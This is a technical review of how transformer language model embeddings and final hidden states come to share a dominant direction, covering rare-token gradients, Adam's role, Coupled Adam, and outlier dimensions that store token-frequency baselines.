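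Over a whole corpus, the embedding of a word that makes up one token in a million is pulled toward a hidden state once for every 999,999 times it is pushed away from one. Each push is small, but if the final hidden states have a long shared mean $m$, nearly all of the pushes have a component along $-m$, and other rare words receive almost the same pushes. If the hidden states pointed evenly in all directions, the pushes would largely cancel. The argument therefore assumes a shared mean, so it can't explain why there is one.

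### Unused and rare tokens

This idea goes back to Gao, He and colleagues (2019), in *Representation Degeneration Problem in Training Natural Language Generation Models*. They found that the word embeddings of an English–German translation transformer formed a narrow cone in a two-dimensional projection, and that nearly all pairs of embeddings had positive cosine similarity. But Word2Vec vectors spread out around the origin, as did the output weights of a small network that recognises handwritten digits. The digit classifier has ten classes of similar size, whereas even a common word like "is" makes up only about 1% of the translation corpus. This contrast fits an explanation based on frequency, but the networks also differ in almost everything else.

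Their main theorem concerns a vocabulary entry that never occurs in the training text. They fix all other parameters at well-optimised values and ask where the loss sends this one vector, $u$. It appears only in the denominators of the softmax, so the task is to minimise

$$\frac{1}{M}\sum_{i=1}^{M} \log\big(\exp(h_i \cdot u) + C_i\big),$$

where $C_i$ is the contribution of all the other tokens to the denominator. Suppose some direction $v$ has a negative dot product with every hidden state. Moving $u$ further along $v$ then lowers every term, so no finite position is best and the optimum lies infinitely far away.

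Such a direction exists exactly when the convex hull of the hidden states, the set of all their weighted averages, does not contain the origin. If every $h_i \cdot v$ is negative, then $\sum_i \alpha_i (h_i \cdot v)$ is also negative, so the weighted average $\sum_i \alpha_i h_i$ cannot be zero. Conversely, if the hull does not contain the origin, there is a plane through the origin with all the hidden states on one side.

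Gao and colleagues argue that LayerNorm makes this condition almost certain. LayerNorm first turns a vector into $n$, whose coordinates sum to zero, and then outputs $h_j = g_j n_j + b_j$ with a learned scale $g$ and bias $b$. Dividing by $g_j$ and summing over the coordinates gives

$$\sum_j \frac{h_j}{g_j} = \sum_j \frac{b_j}{g_j}.$$

The right-hand side is the same for every token. Unless it is zero, all the hidden states lie on a plane that does not pass through the origin, and one of the two directions perpendicular to that plane is the theorem's $v$.

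This result is correct but weaker than it sounds. The plane may pass very close to the origin, and then the hidden states barely lean. The argument also doesn't cover Llama-type models, because their RMSNorm neither centres the coordinates nor adds a bias. Finally, the theorem shows where training leads but not how fast it gets there. The push on an unused token is proportional to its predicted probability, which shrinks exponentially as its logit falls, so under plain gradient descent the logit falls only roughly logarithmically with training time.

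For tokens that do occur, but rarely, the paper splits the loss into sentences without the token and a small share $\epsilon$ of sentences with it. Suppose the loss on the sentences without it is strongly convex, curving upward at a rate of at least $\alpha$ in every direction. Suppose also that the loss on the sentences with it stays below $B$ in magnitude and never curves downward faster than $\beta$. If $\epsilon < \alpha/(\alpha+\beta)$, then adding the sentences that contain the token moves the best position by a distance $D$ that satisfies

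$$D^2 \le \frac{4\epsilon B}{\alpha - \epsilon(\alpha+\beta)}.$$

Two rare words are absent from nearly the same sentences, so their best positions should be close together.

The condition on $\alpha$ is the hardest to meet. Each prediction contributes curvature proportional to $p(1-p)$, which is tiny for a rare token, so most of $\alpha$ has to come from a penalty on vector length. If that penalty is weak, the bound is loose or doesn't apply. The theorem also assumes fixed hidden states, but in training they change along with the embeddings.

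As a remedy, Gao and colleagues added the average cosine between all pairs of embeddings to the loss. Up to constants, this penalty is the squared length of the sum of the unit-length embeddings, so it mostly penalises a shared mean. BLEU scores, which measure overlap with human translations, rose from 27.3 to 28.4 for English to German and from 31.0 to 31.9 for German to English. The shared mean was evidently not helping these models, but the gains don't show what caused it.

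### Tied embeddings

Like GPT-2 and BERT, the translation model used the same matrix for input and output embeddings. Such a matrix also gets a gradient through the input. That gradient depends on the whole network and doesn't follow the formula above.

When a model uses the same embeddings for input and output, their output role seems to shape them more. *Weight Tying Biases Token Embeddings Towards the Output Space* (Lopardo, Harish et al., 2026) compares tied and untied versions of OLMo-1B, an open research model. After a linear map was fitted between the two embedding spaces, the tied vectors had an average cosine of 0.72 with the untied model's output vectors and 0.53 with its input vectors. The two versions were trained on different releases of the data, but a comparison of GPT-Neo-2.7B (tied) with Pythia-2.8B (untied) gave a similar result, 0.64 for output and 0.51 for input.

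This happens because the gradients from the output layer are much larger than those from the input early in training. After 20,000 training steps in the untied OLMo, the average cosine between the vectors and their starting values was 0.56 for the output vectors and 0.87 for the input vectors.

Many larger models, including Llama 3, DeepSeek-V3 and the Qwen3 models from 8B parameters up, now use separate input and output embedding matrices, so drift in the output vectors can't reach the input table. Consistent with this, DeepSeek-V3 and Qwen3-32B had the lowest average cosines among the six input tables in Shravan's comparison. But Gemma-3-1B was nearly as low, at 0.06, even though the Gemma family uses the same matrix for both.

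### A shifted ball instead of a cone

In *Better Embeddings with Coupled Adam*, Stollenwerk and Stollenwerk (2025) recount a 2021 finding that the embeddings of transformer language models form a roughly even ball whose centre has moved away from the origin. This corrected the earlier picture of a cone, which is how such a ball looks from the origin.

Subtracting the mean embedding removes most of the anisotropy. The partition measure, which is near 1 when no direction stands out, rose after centring from 0.39 to 0.98 in BERT base and from 0.12 to 0.91 in GPT-2 small. The exception was RoBERTa-large, where it rose from 0.07 to only 0.64.

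The proposed explanation for this finding, called the common enemy effect, is that at each prediction the softmax pushes the embeddings of all the tokens that didn't come next away from the same hidden state. This affects every embedding, not just those of rare tokens, although rare tokens get fewer pulls in the other direction to offset it. Unlike the theorem of Gao and colleagues, this explanation doesn't require one fixed direction or a model that is otherwise fully trained.

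BERT's vocabulary contains 994 placeholder tokens that never occur in the training data, so training only pushed their vectors away. These vectors have an average cosine similarity of 0.63 with a group of rare tokens and 0.27 with a group of very frequent ones.

Before centring, the partition measure depends almost entirely on the length of the mean embedding $\bar u$. The sum $Z$ is larger along the direction of $\bar u$ than elsewhere by a factor of about $e^{|\bar u|}$, so the measure is about $e^{-|\bar u|}$. For BERT base, the mean has length 0.94, which gives $e^{-0.94} \approx 0.39$, matching the reported value. After centring, the measure is informative, but vectors as short as BERT's can score 0.98 even when one direction holds about 4% of the variance, roughly thirty times an even share.

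### Blocking the push on rare tokens

In *Rare Tokens Degenerate All Tokens*, Yu, Song and colleagues (2021) tested the role of rare tokens by intervening during training. They trained a six-layer transformer with 42 million parameters on Wikipedia text and divided its vocabulary into the most frequent 30% of tokens, the middle 50% and the rarest 20%.

In one run they froze the rarest tokens' vectors at their random starting values. The isotropy of the whole embedding table, again by the partition measure, was 0.74, compared with 0.29 in ordinary training. Overall perplexity stayed at 20.8, but perplexity on the rare tokens rose from 814 to 3,018 because the model could no longer learn their vectors.

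They also unfroze the rare vectors at different points in training. Each time, the isotropy of the rare vectors fell steeply once they began to train, and the isotropy of the frequent vectors fell afterward. This is much better evidence of causation than a comparison of finished models, because the timing of the drop depended on when the vectors were unfrozen.

To find out which part of the gradient was responsible, Yu and colleagues divided the gradient on a rare token's embedding into three parts: a pull from contexts where that token comes next, a push from contexts where a common token comes next, and a push from contexts where a different rare token comes next. Blocking only the push from other rare tokens' contexts left isotropy at 0.32. Blocking the push from common tokens' contexts made the embedding table much more isotropic, and perplexity on rare tokens was almost ten times lower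 than when that push was active.

Their practical method weakens the pushes instead of blocking them. It multiplies the push on a rare token by how many times the token has recently appeared per training step, so a token that appears once in 1,000 steps gets a thousandth of the original push. A smaller adjustment reduces the push on the very rarest tokens from contexts where a less rare token comes next. In a model with GPT-2 medium's architecture, isotropy rose from 0.38 to 0.81. Overall perplexity stayed at 15.51, while perplexity on rare tokens fell from 439 to 75. On MEN, a set of word pairs that people rated for relatedness, the correlation between the ratings and the embeddings' cosines rose from 0.34 to 0.55.

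However, the method also changes what the model learns. Normally the pulls and pushes on a rare token balance when its predicted probability matches its frequency. The method removes most of the push, so they balance at a higher probability. The modified model predicted 345 different rare tokens on the test text, compared with 91 for the ordinary model and 300 in the human-written text. Some of the improvement on rare tokens may come just from predicting them more often.

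Yu and colleagues ran single training runs, all with the Adam optimiser. The choice of optimiser turns out to be crucial.

### The pulls and pushes cancel, except under Adam

Stollenwerk and Stollenwerk object that the common enemy effect leaves out the size of the updates. Adding up the updates of all the output vectors after one prediction gives

$$\sum_i \Delta u_i = \eta\Big(1 - \sum_i p_i\Big)h = 0,$$

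because the probabilities sum to 1. The pull on the true token is exactly as large as all the pushes on the other tokens together. Plain gradient descent (SGD) therefore cannot move the mean output vector, however unequal the frequencies are. Momentum doesn't change this, since it only combines past updates that each sum to zero. The result does require the same learning rate for every token, and it covers only the gradient from the output layer.

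A fixed mean rules out the common shift that accounts for most of the anisotropy in trained embeddings, but the embeddings could still form a cone. If 99 rare tokens each moved one unit one way and a single frequent token moved 99 units the other way, the mean would stay at zero, yet about 98% of pairs would point the same way.

Adam, the usual optimiser for language models, breaks the balance. For every parameter, it keeps running averages of the gradient and the squared gradient, and divides the first by the square root of the second. This makes steps for different parameters more similar in size. Stollenwerk and Stollenwerk found that the average squared gradient of a token's vector is roughly proportional to the token's frequency, with linear fits explaining about 85% of the variation. In effect, Adam divides each token's update by the square root of the token's frequency.

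For example, suppose a vocabulary has three tokens with frequencies 0.7, 0.2 and 0.1, the hidden state is always $h$, and the model predicts each token with probability 1/3. The average update to each token's vector is $\eta(f - 1/3)h$, where $f$ is the token's frequency and $\eta$ is the learning rate.

| Token frequency | Average update, in multiples of $h$ | Divided by the square root of frequency |
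|---|---|---|
| 0.7 | +0.367 | +0.438 |
| 0.2 | −0.133 | −0.298 |
| 0.1 | −0.233 | −0.738 |
| Sum | 0 | about −0.60 |

SGD moves the frequent token one way and the two others the opposite way, so the mean doesn't move. Adam enlarges the updates of the rare tokens most, so their movement away from $h$ outweighs the frequent token's movement toward it. With only three tokens, the squared gradients are not proportional to frequency. If we instead divide the updates by the gradients' actual root mean squares, with $h = 1$, they sum to about −0.31, which is still negative.

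In this example, the drift depends on wrong predictions. Once the model's predictions are calibrated, at 0.7, 0.2 and 0.1, each token's average update is zero under either optimiser, provided the hidden state is fixed and the divisors are constant.

Real training does not seem to reach that resting point. Stollenwerk and Stollenwerk trained 125M-parameter models with standard Adam, and the mean embedding had length 1.10 after a run of 5 billion tokens, 1.58 after a run of 10 billion and 2.14 after a run of 20 billion. One likely reason is that hidden states vary, so prediction errors can correlate with $h$ even if every token has the right probability on average.

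Another possible reason is that Adam's divisor isn't constant. In these experiments, the running average of squared gradients decayed by 5% at each step. If a token's vector receives a pull of size 999 once every 1,000 steps and an opposite push of size 1 at each of the other steps, the two cancel exactly under SGD. Under Adam with the experiments' settings, each pull moves the vector by about 6 times the learning rate, but the pushes that follow move it back by about 800 times the learning rate. The divisor is large just after the pull but shrinks to the size of the pushes within a few hundred steps, so each later push moves the vector by about the full learning rate. A rare token's vector could therefore keep drifting even when its pulls and pushes balance, though this calculation ignores the variation in hidden states, which would enlarge the divisor and slow the drift.

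The rescaling also explains why the interventions of Yu and colleagues worked. They blocked or weakened exactly the pushes that Adam amplifies most. (Adam rescales each coordinate separately too, which may help to explain outlier dimensions.)

### Coupled Adam

If the drift occurs because Adam divides each token's update by a different amount, using the same divisor for every token should stop it. Stollenwerk and Stollenwerk tested this with Coupled Adam, which replaces each token's average squared gradient with the average over the whole vocabulary. It changes only the embedding updates.

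Their smaller experiments used GPT-2's architecture with tied embeddings. They trained models of 125, 355 and 760 million parameters on 5, 10 and 20 billion tokens of web text, with three random seeds for each combination. The larger experiments used a more modern architecture, a different dataset and only one run per setting. Each cell in the table below gives the result for standard Adam, then Coupled Adam. The relative mean is the length of the mean embedding divided by the average length of an embedding. Accuracy is an average over seven language benchmarks. Word similarity is 100 times the correlation between the cosines of word pairs' embeddings and human ratings of those pairs.

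| Parameters, training tokens | Relative mean | Isotropy | Test loss | Accuracy | Word similarity |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 125M, 5B | 0.67 → 0.01 | 0.31 → 0.94 | 3.14 → 3.12 | 34.0% → 33.9% | 15 → 55 |
| 125M, 20B | 0.82 → 0.03 | 0.10 → 0.83 | 3.03 → 2.97 | 34.6% → 35.0% | 5 → 57 |
| 355M, 20B | 0.82 → 0.02 | 0.25 → 0.95 | 2.79 → 2.75 | 36.6% → 37.2% | 5 → 57 |
| 760M, 20B | 0.73 → 0.01 | 0.28 → 0.94 | 2.68 → 2.65 | 38.5% → 39.2% | 3 → 58 |
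| 1.3B, 26B | 0.45 → 0.03 | 0.50 → 0.96 | 2.433 → 2.448 | 40.2% → 39.6% | 53 → 66 |
| 2.6B, 52B | 0.40 → 0.06 | 0.51 → 0.86 | 2.257 → 2.273 | 45.1% → 44.1% | 55 → 66 |
| 1.3B, 105B | 0.43 → 0.09 | 0.40 → 0.82 | 2.278 → 2.277 | 44.6% → 44.7% | 52 → 67 |
| 2.6B, 210B | 0.41 → 0.14 | 0.34 → 0.65 | 2.131 → 2.129 | 49.0% → 49.2% | 54 → 67 |

The effect on the mean is large and appears in every setting. If all embeddings had the same length, a relative mean of 0.82 would imply an average cosine of about 0.67, and 0.03 would imply about 0.001. Each pair of runs used the same architecture, data and objective, so the difference in the mean must come from the optimiser.

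The isotropy column is not separate evidence, because $e^{-|\bar u|}$ comes within 0.03 of the isotropy reported for standard Adam in all nine combinations of model and dataset size in the smaller experiments. The relative mean is a better guide, since isotropy also depends on scale. When Stollenwerk and Stollenwerk made the embedding updates much larger in one variant of Coupled Adam, isotropy fell to 0.01, but the relative mean was only 0.06, word similarity was still 57, and the loss rose by just 0.01.

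Performance changed less than the geometry. In the smaller experiments, Coupled Adam lowered the loss by 0.03–0.06 after 20 billion tokens, and the gain in accuracy was statistically significant for two of the three model sizes. The larger models did slightly worse with Coupled Adam when the amount of data was near the compute-optimal level (the best balance of model size and data for a given compute budget). With four times as much data, their loss was 0.001 or 0.002 lower than with standard Adam, which is effectively a tie because the results come from single runs. The large gain in word similarity was also limited to the smaller experiments, since the larger models already scored above 50 with standard Adam.

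SGD provides a more direct test of the theory. The 125M model's embeddings were trained using SGD with momentum, at a learning rate several hundred times higher than Adam's, while everything else was still trained with Adam. The relative mean stayed at 0.01–0.02 and isotropy at 0.98 or above. After 20 billion tokens the loss was 3.00, between Coupled Adam's 2.97 and standard Adam's 3.03, so the lack of drift doesn't mean the embeddings failed to learn.

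One result doesn't fit the simplest version of the theory. Even with Coupled Adam, the mean embedding of the 2.6B model reached length 0.49 after 210 billion tokens, although the updates from the output layer must sum to zero. Stollenwerk and Stollenwerk suspect the tied embeddings, because the gradients that arrive through the input don't have to sum to zero. This is plausible, but they didn't test it by training an untied model.

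### From output vectors to hidden states

The training objective explains only part of why embeddings drift together. Cross-entropy on tokens of unequal frequency pushes embeddings along a common direction, set by the mean of the final hidden states. These pushes add up to a shift of the whole embedding table only because Adam takes relatively larger steps for rare tokens. If all tokens were equally frequent, Adam's divisors should be nearly equal and the drift should mostly disappear even under standard Adam, but none of these experiments varied the frequencies. Character-level models come closer to such a test because they have few rare tokens.

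The shift also has no effect on predictions. Adding the same vector $c$ to every output vector adds $c \cdot h$ to every logit, and adding a constant to all logits doesn't change the softmax output. The loss therefore doesn't depend on where the centre of the output vectors lies, so it doesn't push the centre back once Adam has moved it. An offset in the hidden states does affect predictions, because it changes different tokens' logits by different amounts.

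In a follow-up, *Output Embedding Centering for Stable LLM Pretraining*, Stollenwerk, Lokrantz and Hertzberg (2026) subtracted the mean output embedding after every training step. They trained models of 16 to 221 million parameters at seven learning rates and measured how far the loss rose above its best value, averaged over the learning rates. For the largest untied model, centering reduced this excess from 0.41 to 0.06. They attribute the improvement to smaller logits. A long mean embedding makes all logits large, which increases rounding errors and can make training diverge.

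The drift of the output vectors can't explain the shared mean of the hidden states either, at least not through the output layer. The gradient for the hidden state is

$$\frac{\partial L}{\partial h} = \sum_i p_i u_i - u_t.$$

The gradient of the loss with respect to a hidden state is the probability-weighted sum of the output vectors minus the target token's output vector, $u_t$. Adding $c$ to every output vector shifts both terms by $c$, because the probabilities total 1, and the shifts cancel. The hidden states therefore receive the same training signal wherever the centre of the output vectors lies.

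In models with tied embeddings, the offset can still enter the residual stream through the input embeddings. Coupled Adam comes close to the experiment of keeping the embedding table centred throughout training, but Stollenwerk and Stollenwerk measured only the embeddings, not the cosines in later layers. Massive activations need a different explanation in any case, because an offset shared by every token can't by itself explain why they occur at only a few tokens.

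## What do the last layers of a next-token predictor use dominant directions for?

An offset shared by the final hidden states affects predictions, so the training objective can reward it. A short calculation shows which offset it rewards.

### The best constant prediction

Suppose a model had to make the same prediction $p$ in every context. If token $w$ makes up a share $f_w$ of the text, the average loss is

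$$-\sum_w f_w \log p_w = -\sum_w f_w \log f_w + \sum_w f_w \log \frac{f_w}{p_w}.$$

The first term on the right doesn't depend on the model. The second is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, a measure of how far apart two distributions are, and it is zero only if $p = f$. The best constant prediction is therefore the unigram distribution. Its logits are $\log f_w$ plus any number shared by all tokens.

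Context $x$ then adjusts this baseline. By Bayes' rule,

$$\log P(w \mid x) = \log f_w + \log \frac{P(x \mid w)}{P(x)}.$$

Suppose "the" makes up 5% of the text and "Monday" 0.01%, but after "The meeting is on" the right probabilities are 2% for "the" and 10% for "Monday". At baseline, the logit of "the" is higher by $\log 500 \approx 6.2$. The context adds $\log 1{,}000 \approx 6.9$ to the logit of "Monday" and subtracts $\log 2.5 \approx 0.9$ from that of "the", so "Monday" ends up ahead by 1.6, which makes it five times as likely.

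A model with a separate output bias for every token could store each token's log frequency, $\log f_w$, there. GPT-2 and the Llama models have no such bias, so the final hidden state has to supply this baseline. It can do so if $h = c + g(x)$, where $c$ is constant and $u_w \cdot c \approx \log f_w$ for every token $w$. One dimension is enough for this if training makes each output vector store its token's log frequency along the same direction. If the output vectors were fixed, a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens would impose 50,000 equations on the few thousand coordinates of $c$.

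The gradient from the output layer leads to the same place. For a bias vector added to the final hidden state, averaging the gradient over the corpus gives

$$\sum_w (\bar p_w - f_w)\, u_w,$$

where $\bar p_w$ is the average probability that the model gives to token $w$. Training stops moving the bias when this sum is zero, which means that average predictions match the corpus frequencies in every direction that the output vectors span. The condition applies to the model's total output. It doesn't require the bias itself to hold the baseline, since other parts of the network can write the same constant.

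### The baseline in GPT-2 and BERT

Kobayashi and colleagues deleted the bias of the final LayerNorm to test how much of the baseline comes from it. They compared the average prediction on 5,000 text sequences with the token frequencies in the training corpus, and measured perplexity.

| Model | KL divergence from corpus frequencies, with bias | Without bias | Perplexity with bias | Without bias |
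|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 small | 0.14 | 0.83 | 19.4 | 65.9 |
| GPT-2 medium | 0.14 | 0.34 | 14.6 | 21.3 |
| GPT-2 large | 0.14 | 0.17 | 12.7 | 13.6 |
| GPT-2 xl | 0.14 | 0.17 | 11.4 | 12.1 |

All four models match the corpus frequencies equally well when intact, but only the smaller ones depend heavily on this bias to do it. The larger models must get most of the baseline from elsewhere. In GPT-2 xl, the bias still points along a frequency direction (its dot products with the output embeddings have a rank correlation of 0.70 with token frequency), but it contributes little to the baseline.

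A model can learn to store token frequencies in a shared vector even when it also has an output bias for every token. BERT has such a bias, but deleting it from BERT base raised the divergence only from 0.20 to 0.23, while deleting the final LayerNorm bias raised it to 0.39. Similarly, the mean state of the small recurrent model barely shrank when the model gained an output bias.

Fine-tuning provides more direct evidence that the training text determines this direction. Kobayashi and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-2 small on abstracts of machine-learning papers. The bias's rank correlation with token frequency in the abstracts rose from 0.38 to 0.62, and its correlation with frequency in the original corpus fell from 0.78 to 0.73.

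### A few coordinates that favour "the"

In many newer models, a few outlier dimensions carry much of the baseline. Macocco and colleagues, who define these as last-layer coordinates with extreme values for at least half of all inputs, tested what they do in eight models. The models read the first 100 words of 50,000 Wikipedia fragments, each 101 words long, and the correct answer was the first token of the last word. The researchers set either the outlier dimensions or all the other dimensions to zero.

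| Model | Outlier dimensions | Accuracy, full model | Without outliers | Outliers only | Distinct tokens predicted, full model | Without outliers | Outliers only |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia-12B | 36 | 43.0% | 34.3% | 4.7% | 7,504 | 11,116 | 195 |
| Mistral-7B | 28 | 46.6% | 41.9% | 1.7% | 6,334 | 7,098 | 712 |
| Llama-3-8B | 12 | 49.2% | 41.8% | 1.2% | 8,034 | 12,030 | 150 |
| OLMo-2-13B | 24 | 52.1% | 41.0% | 7.4% | 8,317 | 13,320 | 655 |
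| Qwen-2.5-14B | 38 | 49.9% | 32.2% | 1.3% | 8,171 | 11,233 | 710 |
| OPT-13B | 4 | 42.7% | 42.5% | 0.0% | 7,911 | 9,026 | 85 |
| Gemma-2-9B | 6 | 48.4% | 48.0% | 0.1% | 8,229 | 8,539 | 79 |
| StableLM-2-12B | 23 | 49.4% | 30.2% | 0.0% | 8,029 | 1,821 | 96 |

In the first five models, zeroing the outliers lowered accuracy by 5 to 18 percentage points and made the predictions more varied. Zeroing the same number of random coordinates never changed accuracy by more than 0.1 points.

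With only their outlier coordinates left, the models predict mostly common words. Pythia-12B, keeping its 36 outliers, predicted "the" for 15,272 of the 50,000 fragments and "a" for 5,015. OLMo-2-13B predicted "the" 21,532 times. Guessing these words is a poor strategy, but it is sometimes right because "the" and "a" account for 7.5% of the correct answers. When Pythia-12B kept 36 random coordinates instead, it made about 7,250 different predictions, almost all wrong.

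Macocco and colleagues also plotted how often Pythia-12B predicts each token against how often the token occurs in Wikipedia, both on logarithmic scales. The slope was 1.35 in the full model and 0.74 without the outliers. A slope above 1 means the model's top guess is a common token more often than common tokens occur in the text. Even a perfectly calibrated model would do this, because a common token is often the likeliest choice in contexts where several rarer ones are also plausible.

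If the outliers always favour common words, the model needs some way to predict anything else. One possibility is that the outliers change with the context and stop favouring "the" where "the" would be wrong. The other is that they stay the same and the remaining coordinates overcome them. To decide between these, Macocco and colleagues split each logit into two sums,

$$z_w = \sum_{i \in \text{outliers}} u_{w,i}\,h_i + \sum_{i \notin \text{outliers}} u_{w,i}\,h_i,$$

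and looked at contexts where the model predicts a token whose count doesn't depend on the outliers. One such token in Pythia-12B is "States". Where the model predicts "States", the outliers still add about 5 to the logit of "the", as much as where it predicts "the" itself. That contribution multiplies the odds of "the" by about 150 relative to a token that gets nothing from the outliers. "States" wins because the other 5,084 coordinates add even more to its logit.

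The same holds on average for the other models in this group. In OLMo-2-13B, the outliers lower the logits of common tokens but lower other tokens' logits more, which has the same effect because the softmax depends only on differences between logits. So in all five models, the outliers act much like the constant $c$ in the derivation, and the remaining coordinates adjust for context.

### Three models that do not fit

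OPT-13B has only four outlier dimensions, and removing them barely changes its accuracy. When only these four are kept, the model predicts "I" for 46,181 of the 50,000 fragments. The outliers' contributions to the logit of "I" add up to almost zero, so Macocco and colleagues suggest that "I" is just the default when the logits contain almost no information. Gemma-2-9B behaves similarly, except that its outliers on their own only mildly favour a space.

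Neither result rules out a constant component in these models. Macocco and colleagues looked for extreme coordinates, and a constant vector can be long without having any. For example, a vector of length 30 spread evenly over Gemma's 3,584 coordinates has a magnitude of only about 0.5 in each. Decoding the mean hidden state through the unembedding would better test whether OPT and Gemma store a frequency baseline without extreme coordinates.

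OPT-13B and Gemma-2-9B are also the only two of the eight models that use the same matrix for input and output embeddings. A large frequency coordinate in such a matrix would enter the residual stream with every input token, which might make the model less likely to store the baseline that way. This can't be the whole explanation, since GPT-2 small also shares its embeddings and stores the baseline along a single direction. With only two such models, the pattern could easily be a coincidence. Gemma's results also call for extra caution because its loss on the correct token was at least 14.9 in a quarter of the contexts, worse than the 12.4 it would get by guessing uniformly over its vocabulary. The upper-quartile loss for the other models was between 3.2 and 4.1.

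StableLM-2-12B is a more serious exception because its outliers have a large effect in the opposite direction. Without them, accuracy drops by 19 points, the number of distinct predictions falls from 8,029 to 1,821, and the slope of predicted against actual frequency rises from 1.27 to 1.72. The outliers evidently make the model predict common tokens less often. On their own, they give a median loss of 27.8, compared with 11.4 for the same number of random coordinates. Extreme last-layer coordinates can therefore have different functions in models trained on the same kind of objective.

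### Where the outliers come from, and when

Because the outliers hardly change with context, Macocco and colleagues expected to find them in fixed weights. They examined the matrix that produces the output of the last feed-forward block, along with the weights and biases of the final normalisation. They decomposed the matrix into its singular vectors, the directions along which it has the strongest output, and counted every entry more than three standard deviations from the mean as a spike.

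In Pythia-12B, 25 of the 43 spikes in the second singular vector fall on outlier dimensions, compared with about 0.3 expected by chance. So do 16 of the 52 spikes in the normalisation weights and 20 of the 39 in the normalisation biases. In Llama-3-8B and OPT-13B, the last feed-forward block seems to be the only source of the outliers, while in StableLM-2-12B the normalisation weights stand out. A normalisation bias isn't necessary, since four of the five models whose outliers favour common words use RMSNorm, which has no bias. These results show only that the positions overlap. Nobody changed the weights to see whether the outliers would disappear.

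Checkpoints from the training of Pythia-12B show that the baseline came before the outliers.

| Training step | Outlier dimensions | Of these, still outliers at the end | Accuracy | Accuracy without outliers | Distinct tokens predicted | Without outliers |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 500 | 1 | 0 | 11.4% | 11.4% | 667 | 671 |
| 2,000 | 7 | 3 | 26.4% | 26.5% | 5,168 | 5,322 |
| 4,000 | 38 | 11 | 31.1% | 30.7% | 6,105 | 6,756 |
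| 16,000 | 22 | 9 | 37.6% | 34.3% | 6,965 | 8,878 |
| 64,000 | 21 | 18 | 41.1% | 35.7% | 7,346 | 10,466 |
| 143,000 | 36 | 36 | 43.0% | 34.3% | 7,504 | 11,116 |

At step 500 the model already predicted words like "the", "that" and "and" too often, although it had only one outlier dimension and didn't depend on it. By step 4,000 it had 38 outliers, but removing them worsened its score by only 0.4 points, and most of them were no longer outliers at the end of training. Outlier dimensions became more important over the rest of the run.

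This order supports part of the explanation based on the training objective. Learning a token-frequency baseline lowers the cross-entropy loss, and the model learned one almost at once. But the loss is the same whether the baseline occupies 36 extreme coordinates or is spread over all 5,120, so the loss alone doesn't explain why the model moved it into a few coordinates.

### Neurons that adjust the baseline

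Some neurons in the last layer adjust how closely the output follows the constant. A neuron is one entry in the hidden layer of a feed-forward block, and it adds a fixed vector to the residual stream in proportion to its activation. Stolfo, Wu and colleagues studied two kinds of these neurons in *Confidence Regulation Neurons in Language Models* (2024).

Token frequency neurons raise or lower each token's logit in proportion to its log frequency. To find them in Pythia-410M, Stolfo and colleagues fixed one neuron at a time at its average activation and measured how much the loss changed. They then repeated this while holding constant the part of the logits that lies along the vector of log frequencies. If most of the effect disappeared, the neuron affected the loss mainly by shifting the logits along that vector. They also found such neurons in GPT-2 small and Pythia-1B.

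They also found that the less certain Pythia-410M is, the closer its output is to the unigram distribution, as one would expect if the model uses context to adjust a frequency baseline. Greater activation of one neuron in the last layer also moves the output toward the unigram distribution, which seems odd because the neuron suppresses common tokens and promotes rare ones. Stolfo and colleagues infer that the model is biased toward common tokens beyond what their frequency justifies.

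Another explanation doesn't require a bias. Suppose "glacier" has a probability of 0.1 in one context out of 100,000 and one in a billion everywhere else. Its overall frequency is about one in a million, but in nearly every context its probability is a thousand times lower. A word like "of" is plausible in many contexts, so its probability usually stays much closer to its frequency. In a typical context, the right prediction therefore favours common words more than the unigram distribution does, even if the average prediction matches the corpus exactly. Moving that prediction toward the unigram distribution raises the probability of rare words.

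Entropy neurons, the second kind, change the model's confidence without favouring any particular tokens. They write large vectors in directions that the unembedding shrinks to almost nothing. The unembedding's singular values measure how strongly it amplifies each direction of the hidden state. In GPT-2 small, about the last dozen of the 768 singular values are nearly zero, and entropy neurons write almost exclusively into the corresponding directions.

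They affect the output through the final normalisation. If the state has length $r$ and a neuron adds a perpendicular component of length $\ell$ that the unembedding ignores, normalising the sum multiplies everything else by

$$\frac{r}{\sqrt{r^2+\ell^2}}.$$

With $\ell = r$ the factor is 0.71, so one token's lead over another shrinks from 4 logits (odds of 55 to 1) to 2.8 (17 to 1). Stolfo and colleagues confirmed that entropy neurons act through the normalisation's scale by fixing a neuron's activation at its average while holding that scale constant. Holding the scale constant made no significant difference for random neurons, but it removed much of the effect of fixing an entropy neuron's activation.

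One of these neurons is especially active when GPT-2 small processes repeated text, which the model continues with high confidence. When Stolfo and colleagues capped the neuron's activation at its average on the first copy, the entropy of the predictions on the second copy fell by up to 70%. The neuron thus makes correct predictions slightly worse but limits the loss when the model is confidently wrong.

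In models with a LayerNorm bias, entropy neurons should also strengthen the frequency baseline relative to the context. LayerNorm adds its bias $b$ after dividing by the scale $s$, so a logit has the form

$$z_w = \frac{1}{s}\,u_w \cdot \big(\gamma \odot (h - \bar h)\big) + u_w \cdot b,$$

where $\gamma$ holds the learned weights, $\odot$ multiplies coordinate by coordinate, and $\bar h$ is the average of the vector's own coordinates. A larger $s$ shrinks the first term and leaves the second alone. If $b$ holds the unigram baseline, as in GPT-2 small, the prediction falls back toward word frequencies. In an RMSNorm model the baseline sits inside the vector that the normalisation rescales, so it shrinks too, and the output should flatten toward a uniform distribution instead.

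### Directions that the unembedding barely amplifies

Cancedda (2024), in *Spectral Filters, Dark Signals, and Attention Sinks*, sorted the unembedding's directions in the same way for three LLaMA-2 models. One singular value was far larger than the rest, and the output vectors' components along its direction closely tracked token frequency. The direction that the unembedding amplifies most is therefore a frequency direction, as expected from the derivation.

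Cancedda focused mainly on the 5% of directions with the smallest singular values, which he called dark. They have little effect on the logits, so a model could use them for signals that shouldn't interfere with its predictions. In LLaMA-2-13B, an early feed-forward block writes a very long vector at the first token, almost entirely in dark directions. Later attention heads use that token as a sink, and the last few layers erase the vector.

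Removing the dark directions from the residual stream after an early or middle layer raised the loss sharply. To test whether the damage came from the first token, Cancedda swapped the dark components between different texts at the same position instead of removing them. Because the first token is the same in every text, this changed every vector except the first token's, and the loss no longer rose sharply. Removing a quarter of all directions after layer 12 while keeping the dark ones raised the loss only from 2.47 to 2.74. At these depths, the dark directions serve mainly to maintain the attention sink.

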